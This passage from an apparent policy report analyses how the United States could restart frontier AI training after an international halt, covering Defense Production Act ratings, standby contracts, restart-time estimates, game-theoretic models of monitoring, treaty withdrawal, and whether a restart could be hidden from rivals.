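The date for the November revival comes from an earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the stopgap law. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). These large majorities suggest that Congress will probably renew the Act again, but the votes were on funding the whole government, and the House voted only a month before the Act would have expired.

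During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. If Moderna had signed its contract in August 2020 and the Act had lapsed at the end of that month, officials couldn't have added the rating in September. Suppliers still have to carry out rated contracts signed before the lapse. They also keep their protection from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delay, because that section of the Act doesn't expire.

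Haynes Boone thinks agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under existing contracts that let the government order as needed without fixing the quantity in advance. If so, the Defense Department could prepare for a restart inexpensively by signing a rated contract of this kind with cloud companies or equipment makers while the Act was in force, and placing the orders later. A supplier might challenge such an order, since that reading is only arguable.

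The section on voluntary agreements doesn't expire either. It lets competing companies cooperate on national defense under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Willing cloud companies could use such an agreement to pool chips for one training run, even during a lapse.

A rating also requires a funded government contract. Under the stopgap law, agencies can't start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, Smith reports, and the Defense Department can't begin new kinds of production. If a restart began under similar terms, Congress might have to pass a funding law before officials could sign the rated contract. That could take longer than the 15 working days a supplier has to answer the order.

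### The proposed reform

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would make the Defense Production Act more stable but limit when presidents could use ratings. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and two Democrats, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. In June, Davidson also offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

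The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would allow priority ratings only to address a national emergency or natural disaster declared by the president, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. Under current law, the president needs only to consider a rating necessary or appropriate for national defense. The bill would also extend the expiring parts of the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. According to the report, no senator had introduced a matching bill by 13 August.

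This change would matter more for a planned restart than for a sudden one. If American intelligence found that China was secretly training a model beyond the agreed limits, the president could easily declare a national emergency. If the halt reached its agreed end date, an emergency would be harder to justify, though presidents have declared emergencies for much weaker reasons and kept some in force for decades. Declaring one would also show other countries that the United States was in a hurry.

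Another part of the bill would help by requiring agencies to develop a "consistent and unified" system of priorities. The director of an interagency committee would coordinate how they used it. A data center developer might then be able to get chips, transformers and fuel under one set of rules.

The administration has already prepared part of the legal case for priority ratings on electrical equipment. The president determined in 2026 that transformers, transmission lines and other grid components are essential to national defense, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Officials issued the determination to spend Title III money, so it doesn't impose any priority ratings. But a transformer maker would find it hard to argue in court that its products were unrelated to national defense.

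### What ratings could do after each kind of halt

If the halt left the clusters intact, the most useful rated order would be for computing time. Title I covers services as well as goods, so a cloud company would have to move other customers off its machines if it couldn't otherwise meet the delivery date. For example, if the government placed a rated order for the capacity that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, SpaceX might have to give the government that capacity without waiting for the 90-day notice period to end, and Anthropic couldn't claim damages for the delay. This would save at most three months, and less if Anthropic agreed to leave early. A company that used its cluster only for its own models and had sold no computing time for two years could refuse the order.

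If owners had moved their chips to monitored sites, the government couldn't use a rating to seize them. The 1950 Act originally let the president requisition property, but that power expired long ago. Officials would have to rent the chips where they were or persuade the owners to sell. Ratings would help more with the new site, which would need transformers, cooling equipment and perhaps turbines. If American factories had years of orders to fill for utilities and other industries, a rating could bring deliveries forward by a year or more. If demand had collapsed during the halt, an ordinary order might arrive about as quickly as a rated one.

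If the chips were gone and the factories had closed, ratings would do little at first, because there would be no output to redirect. They could help later, when companies began to rebuild. Three of the largest makers of chipmaking tools, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. With Commerce's approval, a new American factory could get their machines ahead of foreign buyers. The most advanced lithography machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands, so the factory would need Dutch cooperation to get them.

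Memory would remain the hardest part to get after any halt that required new chips. In a global shortage, a priority rating could at best redirect Micron's share and Nvidia's finished GPUs between buyers. To get more memory from South Korea, the United States would have to outbid other buyers, persuade the Korean government to help, or wait for new factories.

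## Whether purchase contracts and early construction would work for AI capacity

In 2020 federal contracts paid some companies to prepare vaccine plants earlier than they could have afforded to on their own. AI companies can now afford to build early without that help. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Some of that pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but at this rate they spend as much every nine days as the government's 2020 contracts with all six vaccine developers were worth.

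More money wouldn't necessarily make AI companies build faster. In October Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. A federal subsidy wouldn't have sped up those deliveries.

Recent presidents have disagreed about whether the government should help pay. President Biden's *Executive Order 14141* (January 2025) offered federal land for frontier data centers but required companies to pay for the buildings, power plants and transmission lines. President Trump revoked it that July and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which directs the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support that could include loans, grants and offtake agreements. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a project produces, so it works much like the advance purchase commitments of 2020. Such a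 promise adds little while private customers are competing for every new cluster.

### Why a halt would bring the problem back

During a halt, a cluster that serves users would still earn money, so its owner would have good reason to maintain it. But no customer would pay for the things that only training needs, such as a network that joins all the chips at a site and a team that can run them as a single job. The owner could save money by cutting these.

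The government would be almost the only buyer for readiness to train, so the hold-up problem would return. A company that had kept a cluster ready for five years would have little bargaining power if officials then offered a low price. It would also have to wait much longer than the vaccine makers did to learn whether its investment would be used. Vaccine trials were due to produce results within months, while a halt might last for decades, and keeping the cluster ready would cost the company money every year.

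Paying only on success, as the government did with Pfizer, would therefore work badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 10% chance of ending each year and that a cluster's chips last four years. The chance that the halt ends while the chips are still useful is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A company that gets paid only if training restarts would have to charge about 2.9 times its costs to break even on average, or nearly nine times if the yearly chance of a restart is 3%. Few companies would trust a future government to pay that much, so the government would have to cover most of the cost during the halt.

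### Three possible contracts

The government could pay for standby capacity, buy an option on computing time, or subsidize scarce parts.

| | Standby capacity | Option on computing time | Scarce parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The owner of an idle cluster or site | A cloud company whose cluster serves users | Makers of transformers and similar equipment |
| What the government gets | Equipment that is ready to use | The right to take over the cluster at a set price | Bigger factories or a stock of parts |
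| When it pays | Every year | A premium every year and the full price on restart | As factories expand or deliver |
| If the halt never ends | It pays until it cancels and recovers little | It loses the premiums | Utilities can use the parts |

#### Standby capacity

A standby contract would resemble the reserve vaccine centers that the government set up in 2012. Emergent's failure shows that paying a yearly fee to maintain a building doesn't ensure that it can be used when needed. Officials could tie part of the fee to regular drills in which staff start the whole cluster and run a large training job.

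The halt itself might prevent such drills. Under the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could train for only about 15 minutes before it broke the agreement. Many of the faults that engineers need to practice on appear only over days or weeks. An agreement could exempt longer drills if the operators deleted the resulting model, but other countries would have good reason to refuse, because a drill looks exactly like a real training run until the model is deleted.

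The contract would also need to cover a prolonged halt. A contract length of about four years would let officials decide at each renewal whether to buy new chips. If the government could cancel earlier, the owner would want a fee for winding down, much as most of the vaccine contracts guaranteed payment for work already done.

#### An option on computing time

Under an option contract, a cloud company would keep serving users, but the government could take over its cluster with, say, 30 days' notice, at a price fixed in advance. Officials would then train a model themselves or let an AI company do it. The government had similar options to buy extra doses of Moderna's vaccine.

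The premium would mainly compensate customers for the risk of losing service. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which costs $15 billion a year, allows a rough estimate. If a similar customer wanted a 10% discount (an invented figure) for accepting that risk, the premium would be $1.5 billion a year. In return, the government would have a claim on machines that people use and repair every day, though the operators could still lose their skill at training AI models.

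The contract would have to define carefully what the government could take over. If it specified only a number of chips, the company could meet the terms with chips spread over twenty small sites. Biden's order took a better approach, defining a frontier data center by whether a developer could use it, "within a reasonable time frame", to make a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day. A contract would need to replace "reasonable" with a number of months, and to set a fixed benchmark if the halt allowed models to keep improving.

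#### Scarce parts

Biden's order also told the energy secretary to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand, and to consider buying transformers and other critical grid parts so that American manufacturers would be confident enough to expand. The government would later sell the parts at times that suited the market.

Federal purchases of transformers could work well in a halt. If data center construction collapsed, transformer makers would lose orders and might close production lines, and the purchases could keep some of those lines open. If the halt never ended, the government could sell the transformers to utilities and would probably get much of its money back. Subsidies for glass vials had a similar advantage in 2020.

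Stockpiling chips would be a worse investment than stockpiling electrical transformers. A transformer can work for decades, but a chip stored for six years will be well behind newer ones if chipmakers keep improving their designs.

### The cost of holding a gigawatt idle

For a cluster that used Nvidia's H100 chips, IFP put the capital cost of the data center at about $45,000 per chip in 2024. It spread that cost over four years. At Colossus 1, 100,000 of these chips ran on 139 megawatts, so a gigawatt would supply about 719,000:

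```
719,000 chips × $45,000  ≈ $32.4 billion
$32.4 billion ÷ 4 years  ≈ $8.1 billion a year
```

Electricity would add about 5%, or $0.4 billion a year, if the cluster ran at full power, and much less if it sat idle. Staff, repairs and interest would cost extra.

A newer cluster would cost more, at $11 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $44 billion per gigawatt spread over the same four years. Keeping one gigawatt idle would therefore cost roughly $8–11 billion a year, or 1.1–1.5% of what the four big technology companies expect to spend in 2026. Two years of this would cost roughly as much as the 2020 vaccine contracts.

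| What stays ready | Calculation | Yearly cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, 2024 prices | $32.4 billion ÷ 4 years | $8.1 billion |
| Whole cluster, 2025 prices | $44 billion ÷ 4 years | $11 billion |
| Whole cluster, 2025 prices, longer life | $44 billion ÷ 8 years | $5.5 billion |
| Building, cooling and power only | $14 billion ÷ 15 years | $0.9 billion |

The eight-year and fifteen-year lifetimes are assumptions. Eight years could be reasonable for idle chips, because old chips could still train a model like the best one from before the halt. The government would need to replace them sooner to keep up with a rival that had newer chips.

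These sums are for a newly purchased cluster. If the cluster already existed when the halt began, its owner would have spent the money anyway, and the cost of leaving it idle would be the rent the chips could have earned. That might be more than $11 billion a year if demand for running models were strong, or very little if the halt left a glut of chips.

Keeping only the building, cooling and power supply costs about a tenth as much as keeping the whole cluster, and it preserves the part that takes longest to replace. A gigawatt site takes 13 to 25 months to build, while factories already in operation can make a finished accelerator in four to six months, and some chips could come from clusters that had been serving users. The difficulty would be as much political as technical, because an empty building with a gigawatt connection is hard to defend when local electricity bills are rising.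 A tenant who agreed to leave at short notice would make the site easier to defend and pay some of the cost.

### What Title III has funded so far

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president fund industrial capacity, so it is the obvious legal basis for some of these contracts. It had not yet been used for AI data centers when IFP proposed this in early 2025. IFP wanted the government to lend money for the data centers' power supply and require strong security in return. It also argued that Title III lending might let agencies waive environmental reviews, but conceded that projects funded under Title III had always undergone these reviews and that federal regulations required them.

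Congress put $1 billion into Title III in the budget law of July 2025, available until 30 September 2027. The authority to use it could lapse sooner, because Title III is among the parts of the Act due to expire on 11 December 2026.

In *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10*, dated 20 April 2026, Trump found that American industry couldn't be expected to supply enough grid equipment in time without federal action. The equipment includes transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, the steel for transformer cores, and the tools for making them. The determination authorizes purchases and purchase commitments, so the Energy Department could already sign advance contracts for transformers like those in Biden's revoked order. It also waives the usual conditions for Title III spending. Trump issued four other energy determinations with the same waiver, according to the law firm Akin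 Gump's summary, *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*.

A presidential determination permits spending on transformers but doesn't by itself increase the supply. Biden had already issued one in June 2022, in the White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022), yet in 2025 buyers still faced a wait of about three years.

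The table lists awards that Roll Call and the Energy Department had reported by late October 2026. Most of the amounts are upper limits.

| Project | Award | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million | Not stated |
| Transmission line in Alaska | $150 million | Not stated |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million | Not stated |
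| Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | Two or four years |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | Not stated |

These awards total up to $742 million, two-thirds of it for coal. None is for a transformer factory or a data center. Vice President JD Vance also announced support for a Texas oil refinery, without giving an amount. The budget law didn't say which projects should get the money, and Roll Call reports that Republican candidates in competitive races featured in several of the announcements. A fund for standby computing could become political in the same way.

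The Alaska line would run about 223 miles and give the grid a second route between the state's main population centers and its military bases. The federal award covers just over a third of the planned $418 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026).

The Virginia and West Virginia project is more relevant to data centers. Workers would put better wires on existing routes and install monitors that show how much power the lines can safely carry at any moment. This should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, less than a third of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 uses. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) gives the project's length as 48 months, while Roll Call gives it as two years. The department expects it to be one to four years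 faster than conventional upgrades, but even two years is longer than xAI took to build Colossus 2. The government would have to provide Title III money for the grid well before a restart for it to be useful then.

The whole $1 billion fund would pay to keep a gigawatt idle for five or six weeks. The grid is getting more money from a separate source. The Department of Energy is putting $1.9 billion into advanced transmission projects, which it expects to add 23 gigawatts of grid capacity (Howland, 2026, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*). On 30 October it also offered up to $187 million for American-made materials and components and up to $50 million for refurbishing old equipment (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*). Officials are spending this money to cut bills and reduce imports,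 but the extra power could also shorten a restart.

### Building during a halt

Vaccine companies could prepare their factories openly during the trials because no agreement forbade it and a plant full of unproven vaccine threatened nobody. Building a training cluster during an AI halt might break the halt agreement. Even if it didn't, other countries could reasonably take it as a sign that the United States was preparing to leave the agreement.

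This difference matters more than any of the contract terms, because the vaccine program saved time by starting production work before regulators allowed the vaccines to be sold. With AI, the agreement might prohibit the early work as well as the training.

A fixed end date for a halt would tell everyone when training could resume, but it might not avoid the problem. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use its last months to get ready. The parties might then have to extend the limits to cover preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. At recent building speeds, a developer that wanted a gigawatt site ready on the first day after a three-year halt would have to start construction one to two years before the halt ended.

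Finke also warns that an end date would give interested groups an occasion to lobby over renewal. The design of the contracts would affect which side companies took. A company earning a generous standby fee would want the halt to continue, while one owed a large payment on restart would want it to end. An option priced near the market rate would give its owner less reason to care either way.

In 2020, public contracts helped convince companies and their suppliers that the government was serious, but a public contract for standby training capacity would convince rivals of the same thing. A secret contract would be worse if rivals discovered it, especially if, as Finke assumes, the main penalty for breaking an agreement is damage to a country's reputation.

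### Preparation with another use

Some preparations have ordinary uses that would continue during a halt. The table applies the rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues, though the entries for buildings and networks are inferences from the draft's general approach.

| Preparation | Ordinary use during the halt | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants, transmission lines, transformers | Homes, factories, other data centers | Allowed |
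| Data center buildings and cooling | Running existing models, other computing | Allowed |
| Chips for running models | Running existing models | Allowed at monitored sites |
| A network that joins a whole site for one job | Very little | Disputed |
| Small training runs for practice | Smaller models | Approval needed above 10^22 operations |
| Research on frontier training | None | Banned |
| Training above 10^24 operations | None | Banned |

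The network is the hardest item to classify. A company can run a large model on dozens of closely connected chips, but frontier training may need hundreds of thousands to work together. Inspectors would therefore question a training network installed across a site that supposedly only served users. The company could leave out the extra switches and cables until the halt ended, or let inspectors keep them under seal nearby. Either choice would give other countries some reassurance, but it would lengthen the restart by the time it takes to install and test the network.

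Permitted preparation can still worry a rival, because a new substation looks the same whether its owner plans to serve chatbots or train a forbidden model, and it shortens breakout time either way. The rival would have to judge by the amount of power and the number of chips, since it couldn't verify what the owner intended.

For computing itself, an option on a cluster that serves users is probably the easiest of the three contracts to defend, because the buildings and chips all have a legitimate use. A clause that let the government remove the users to train a model would be harder to defend. Officials could write it as a general right to computing time in an emergency, which might also cover a cyberattack or an epidemic, but a suspicious rival would probably still read it as a plan to restart training.

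## How long an AI restart would take and what that means for an agreement to halt

A rival's concern about American preparations to restart AI development should depend on how many months those preparations would save. Recent data center projects and the 2020 vaccine contracts provide enough data for a rough estimate.

### A formula for restart time

```
restart time  = decision and contracting
              + the longer of (getting chips, preparing a powered site)
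              + installation and testing

breakout time = restart time + training time
```

The table applies the formula to the three starting points, with low and high values in months. The totals are illustrations, not forecasts, because several inputs are guesses.

| Step | A: clusters intact | B: chips moved | C: chips gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and contracting | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Getting chips | 0–3 | 1–3 | 6–60 |
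| Preparing a powered site | 0 | 8–20 | 8–38 |
| Installation and testing | 1–3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Restart time** | **2–15** | **14–34** | **14–74** |
| Training | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| **Breakout time** | **5–21** | **17–40** | **17–80** |

The values rest on these assumptions:

- The goal is a cluster the size of Colossus 2. Money, permits and trained staff are available, and the country doesn't wait out a notice period.
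- The Army signed its Moderna contract in about a month, while ordinary weapons contracts took a median of about nine.
- In A, the chips are either idle or rented to a customer with 90 days' notice. In B, trucks move them in a month, or owners take three months to agree to a sale (a guess).
- In C, the low value is for chip factories that are still running and have no queue. The high value allows five years to build new factories and get them working well, which is also a guess.
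- Five of the 13 to 25 months that recent gigawatt sites took go under installation, in line with Epoch AI's 150-day allowance. The high value for C uses the slowest site in Epoch AI's range, about 3.6 years according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).
- Installation in A and all the training times are guesses.

In the slow version of A, contracting takes 9 of the 15 months. A company that already owned its cluster and needed no federal contract could skip most of that time. In B, the site takes longest in both versions. In C, the site takes longest unless the chip factories have closed, in which case the chips do.

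Staffing could change the result for A more than for the others. If a training team needed six months to hire and practice, at the same time as the other preparations, the low value for A would rise from 2 months to 8. The low values for B and C would stay at 14 because their sites take eight months anyway.

The estimates for B and C could also be too long, because better training methods might reduce the number of chips needed. And a country can break an agreement long before it gets back to the frontier.

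### What each Warp Speed mechanism would save

The next table changes one thing at a time and then combines all three mechanisms. The figures are restart times in months.

| | A: clusters intact | B: chips moved | C: chips gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 2–15 | 14–34 | 14–74 |
| Priority ratings | 2–12 | 14–22 | 14–74 |
| Contracts signed during the halt | 2–5 | 14–26 | 14–66 |
| Sites built during the halt | 2–15 | 7–17 | 12–74 |
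| All three | 2–4 | 7–9 | 12–66 |

The row for ratings assumes that a rated order removes the 90-day wait in A. In B, it assumes that slow sites are delayed only by waiting for transformers and turbines from American factories, so ratings let them match the fastest recent site. The assumption for B is generous, since many large transformers come from abroad.

Contracts signed in advance shorten the first step to one month and, in A, let the government take over a cluster with 30 days' notice. Early construction eliminates the time needed to prepare a site.

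Building sites early saves the most time in B because it removes the slowest step. It is also the only one of the three measures that helps in the fast version of B, where there is no queue to skip and the contract takes only a month. In the slow version of C, the three measures together save only eight of the 74 months. Keeping the chip factories open through the halt would save 22 months by itself, and the site would then become the slowest step.

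Of the three, officials could leave only ratings until after the decision to restart. They could also sign new contracts quickly, as they did in 2020. At that year's median of 54 days, contracting would take about two months instead of nine, cutting the slow version of A from 15 months to 8 without any preparation during the halt.

### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

If a country catches its rival cheating, it needs enough time to respond. Gan models this problem with two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The roles are generic, though many of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's work on pacing AI development, including a pause by the United States and China. Both countries stop research that would make AI more capable, but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before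 the follower reaches the level where the leader stopped.

Catching up takes 12 months at first, twice the follower's original lag. It takes this long because the follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to learn as it gets closer.

Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, but the growth still shortens the catch-up time to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

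#### Where month 18.9 comes from

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6.

Suppose that monitoring turns up violations at an average rate of *m* a month, and that the cheater needs *w* months to catch up. The chance that it escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw). If monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

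2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which means that

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter catch-up time therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring closely enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

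In this model, at the minimum monitoring rate needed to deter cheating, monitors would catch a cheater in time in only about 32% of cases. A government that wanted better odds would have to pay for more monitoring, so its agreement would end sooner.

#### What moves the date

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
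| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, and leader needs two months to restart | 25.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The gains from safety research and cheaper monitoring can't be added together, because Gan measures each separately from the baseline of month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring is enough by itself to reach month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and the game stops at month 31.8 because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Adding safety research therefore could not produce a later date.

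In the safety research case, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and lets others verify it. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat, although the extra safety work doesn't slow down a country that does cheat.

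The baseline assumes that the leader can restart instantly. Each month of restart time shortens the agreement by about four months, and if the leader needs more than about 5.1 months (12 − 6.89), an agreement can't hold even at the start. Only A is fast enough to meet that limit, and its slow version meets it only if the government has signed contracts in advance.

The test is too harsh on B and C, though, because Gan's follower cheats with clusters that already work. If the follower also had to reassemble its chips, it would take longer to catch up. Suppose the leader needs nine months to restart and the follower needs seven before it can begin cheating. The leader then loses roughly two months of response time instead of nine. Unequal restart times weaken an agreement most, for example if one country disperses its chips and the other keeps a hidden cluster.

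A limit on new chips would help more directly. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because computing capacity grows, so if both countries froze their stock of chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. But under a freeze, AI companies couldn't keep adding chips to serve more users.

#### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. The finding that growing computing power shortens the response time is more reliable than any particular date, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

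An agreement also depends on the gap in computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, so no agreement could begin at the baseline monitoring cost. China doesn't seem close to that. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate compares individual sites, not countries, but it fits the baseline better than an assumption of equal computing power.

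A more basic doubt is whether the leader would really restart. If racing carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and an agreement becomes supportable from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, the threat is credible, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. A government that is too frightened of AI to restart could therefore fail to deter cheating even if it had excellent restart capacity.

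Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The leader still reaches the most advanced milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's cheating is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

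### Notice before leaving

A country that leaves an agreement openly has to give notice, which gives the others time to prepare. Finke bases the recommended 4-month notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could build a data center. Members need to be able to leave before that country overtakes them, so the notice period can't be longer than the time it would need to build one.

Four months is short compared with the notice periods in most international agreements. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten require longer notice.

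| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention, Chemical Weapons Convention | About 3 months |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| START | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months |

If a training run at the permitted limit required a gigawatt site, which takes more than a year to build, the same reasoning would allow about 12 months' notice. Finke also notes the opposite risk, that construction could get faster. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

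Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves. During the 12-month notice period, their draft would require it to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A country that complied would start the period in A or B and finish in C. It would then need at least another 14 months to restart, and the others could still act against it, with military force as a last resort.

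A government that wanted to resume training would gain almost nothing by withdrawing lawfully under these terms, so it would be tempted to ignore them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They also mention stronger options that would not depend on the departing country's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries renewed the chips' licenses. With either in place, a country with an intact cluster might not be able to restart quickly.

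A notice period can still be useful when the country giving notice is undecided. North Korea first announced its withdrawal in 1993, then reversed the decision before the notice ran out.

A country that does follow the rules can prepare during the notice period if the agreement allows it. Four months' notice would then add little or nothing to most of the restart times in the tables, while twelve months' notice would delay any country that could otherwise restart sooner.

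American law might add a delay. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under this "mirror principle", a president couldn't withdraw the United States alone from a halt that Congress had helped approve. Presidents have acted alone, as George W. Bush did when he took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But if the principle held, the decision to leave could take much longer than the one month in the fast scenarios, and other countries would hear the debate.

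### Reassurance and alarm

The right to leave a treaty can make countries more willing to join it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory for environmental treaties. A withdrawal clause protects a state if other members leave or circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from another member's sudden exit.

The ability to restart quickly is a similar kind of insurance, and the clause does little without it. Suppose the United States halts training and discovers two years later that China has cheated. If it can restart in four months, it has lost some progress by joining the agreement, but if it needs six years, it may never catch up. An American president would find it much easier to sign in the first case, and so would a Chinese leader with the same worry about the United States.

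The capacity to restart is also more valuable if the halt is likely to fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's argument that a complete and permanent pause would probably collapse and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse geopolitical conditions.

A short American restart time would give China less warning. With all three mechanisms in place and its clusters intact, the United States could have a new frontier model 5 to 10 months after deciding to build one. China would have to detect the decision, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. It might respond by preparing its own quick restart, which would then worry the United States. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

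In Gan's model, a faster restart by the leader makes the agreement last longer because it discourages the follower from cheating. But the results for restart time barely account for the follower's fear that the leader will cheat, because the baseline always gives the follower 12 months to respond. When Gan lets that response time shrink as computing power grows, and assumes that the leader wins if it makes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

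Removing the chips would give both sides more warning, but it would make any hidden chips more valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. Companies had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be

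15,000,000 × 0.015 = 225,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a fifth of Colossus 2. While both countries kept millions of working chips, a secret project of that size would probably fall behind. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast on Plan A, report its authors' view that a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same 225,000 could be the most powerful cluster in the world, and it would take the others years to match it. (This assumes that one country holds all the missing chips, which is unlikely.)

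Neither a very fast nor a very slow restart is obviously safer. The ability to restart quickly probably does more good than harm when both countries have it and each can quickly see whether the other is using it. If only one country has it, or if inspections are poor, it is more reasonable to be alarmed by it.

### Could a mobilization stay secret?

A restart that used priority ratings on a large scale would be hard to hide. For a cluster like Colossus 2, rated orders would go to Nvidia, server builders, cooling companies and electrical equipment makers, and then to their suppliers. Customers whose orders were delayed might also complain in public, as Horizon Therapeutics did in 2020.

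A small purchase might go unnoticed among the roughly 360,000 rated orders that federal agencies place each year, and the Pentagon can classify what some of them are for. But an order for hundreds of thousands of GPUs would take a noticeable part of Nvidia's output. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs probably get their chips through traceable channels at some point, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips each country has declared.

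New construction is even easier to see. Epoch AI uses free satellite images to tell when workers clear land and put roofs on buildings, and identifies cooling equipment from the air. By September 2026 it was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI is a small research group and did this without the satellites or spies of a major government. The method has limits, though, since more than half of the world's capacity was at sites it wasn't tracking.

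Power is another clue, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Scher and colleagues think burying the lines would take a long time and be visible to satellites.

These signs help least with the fastest kind of restart. If the United States switched an existing cluster from serving users to training, no one would need to clear land or order an electrical transformer, and the building would look the same from above. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale data centers to come online in 2026, each with a different operator, so this kind of restart could happen at several sites. Users who lost service would notice, but a company might blame a capacity shortage.

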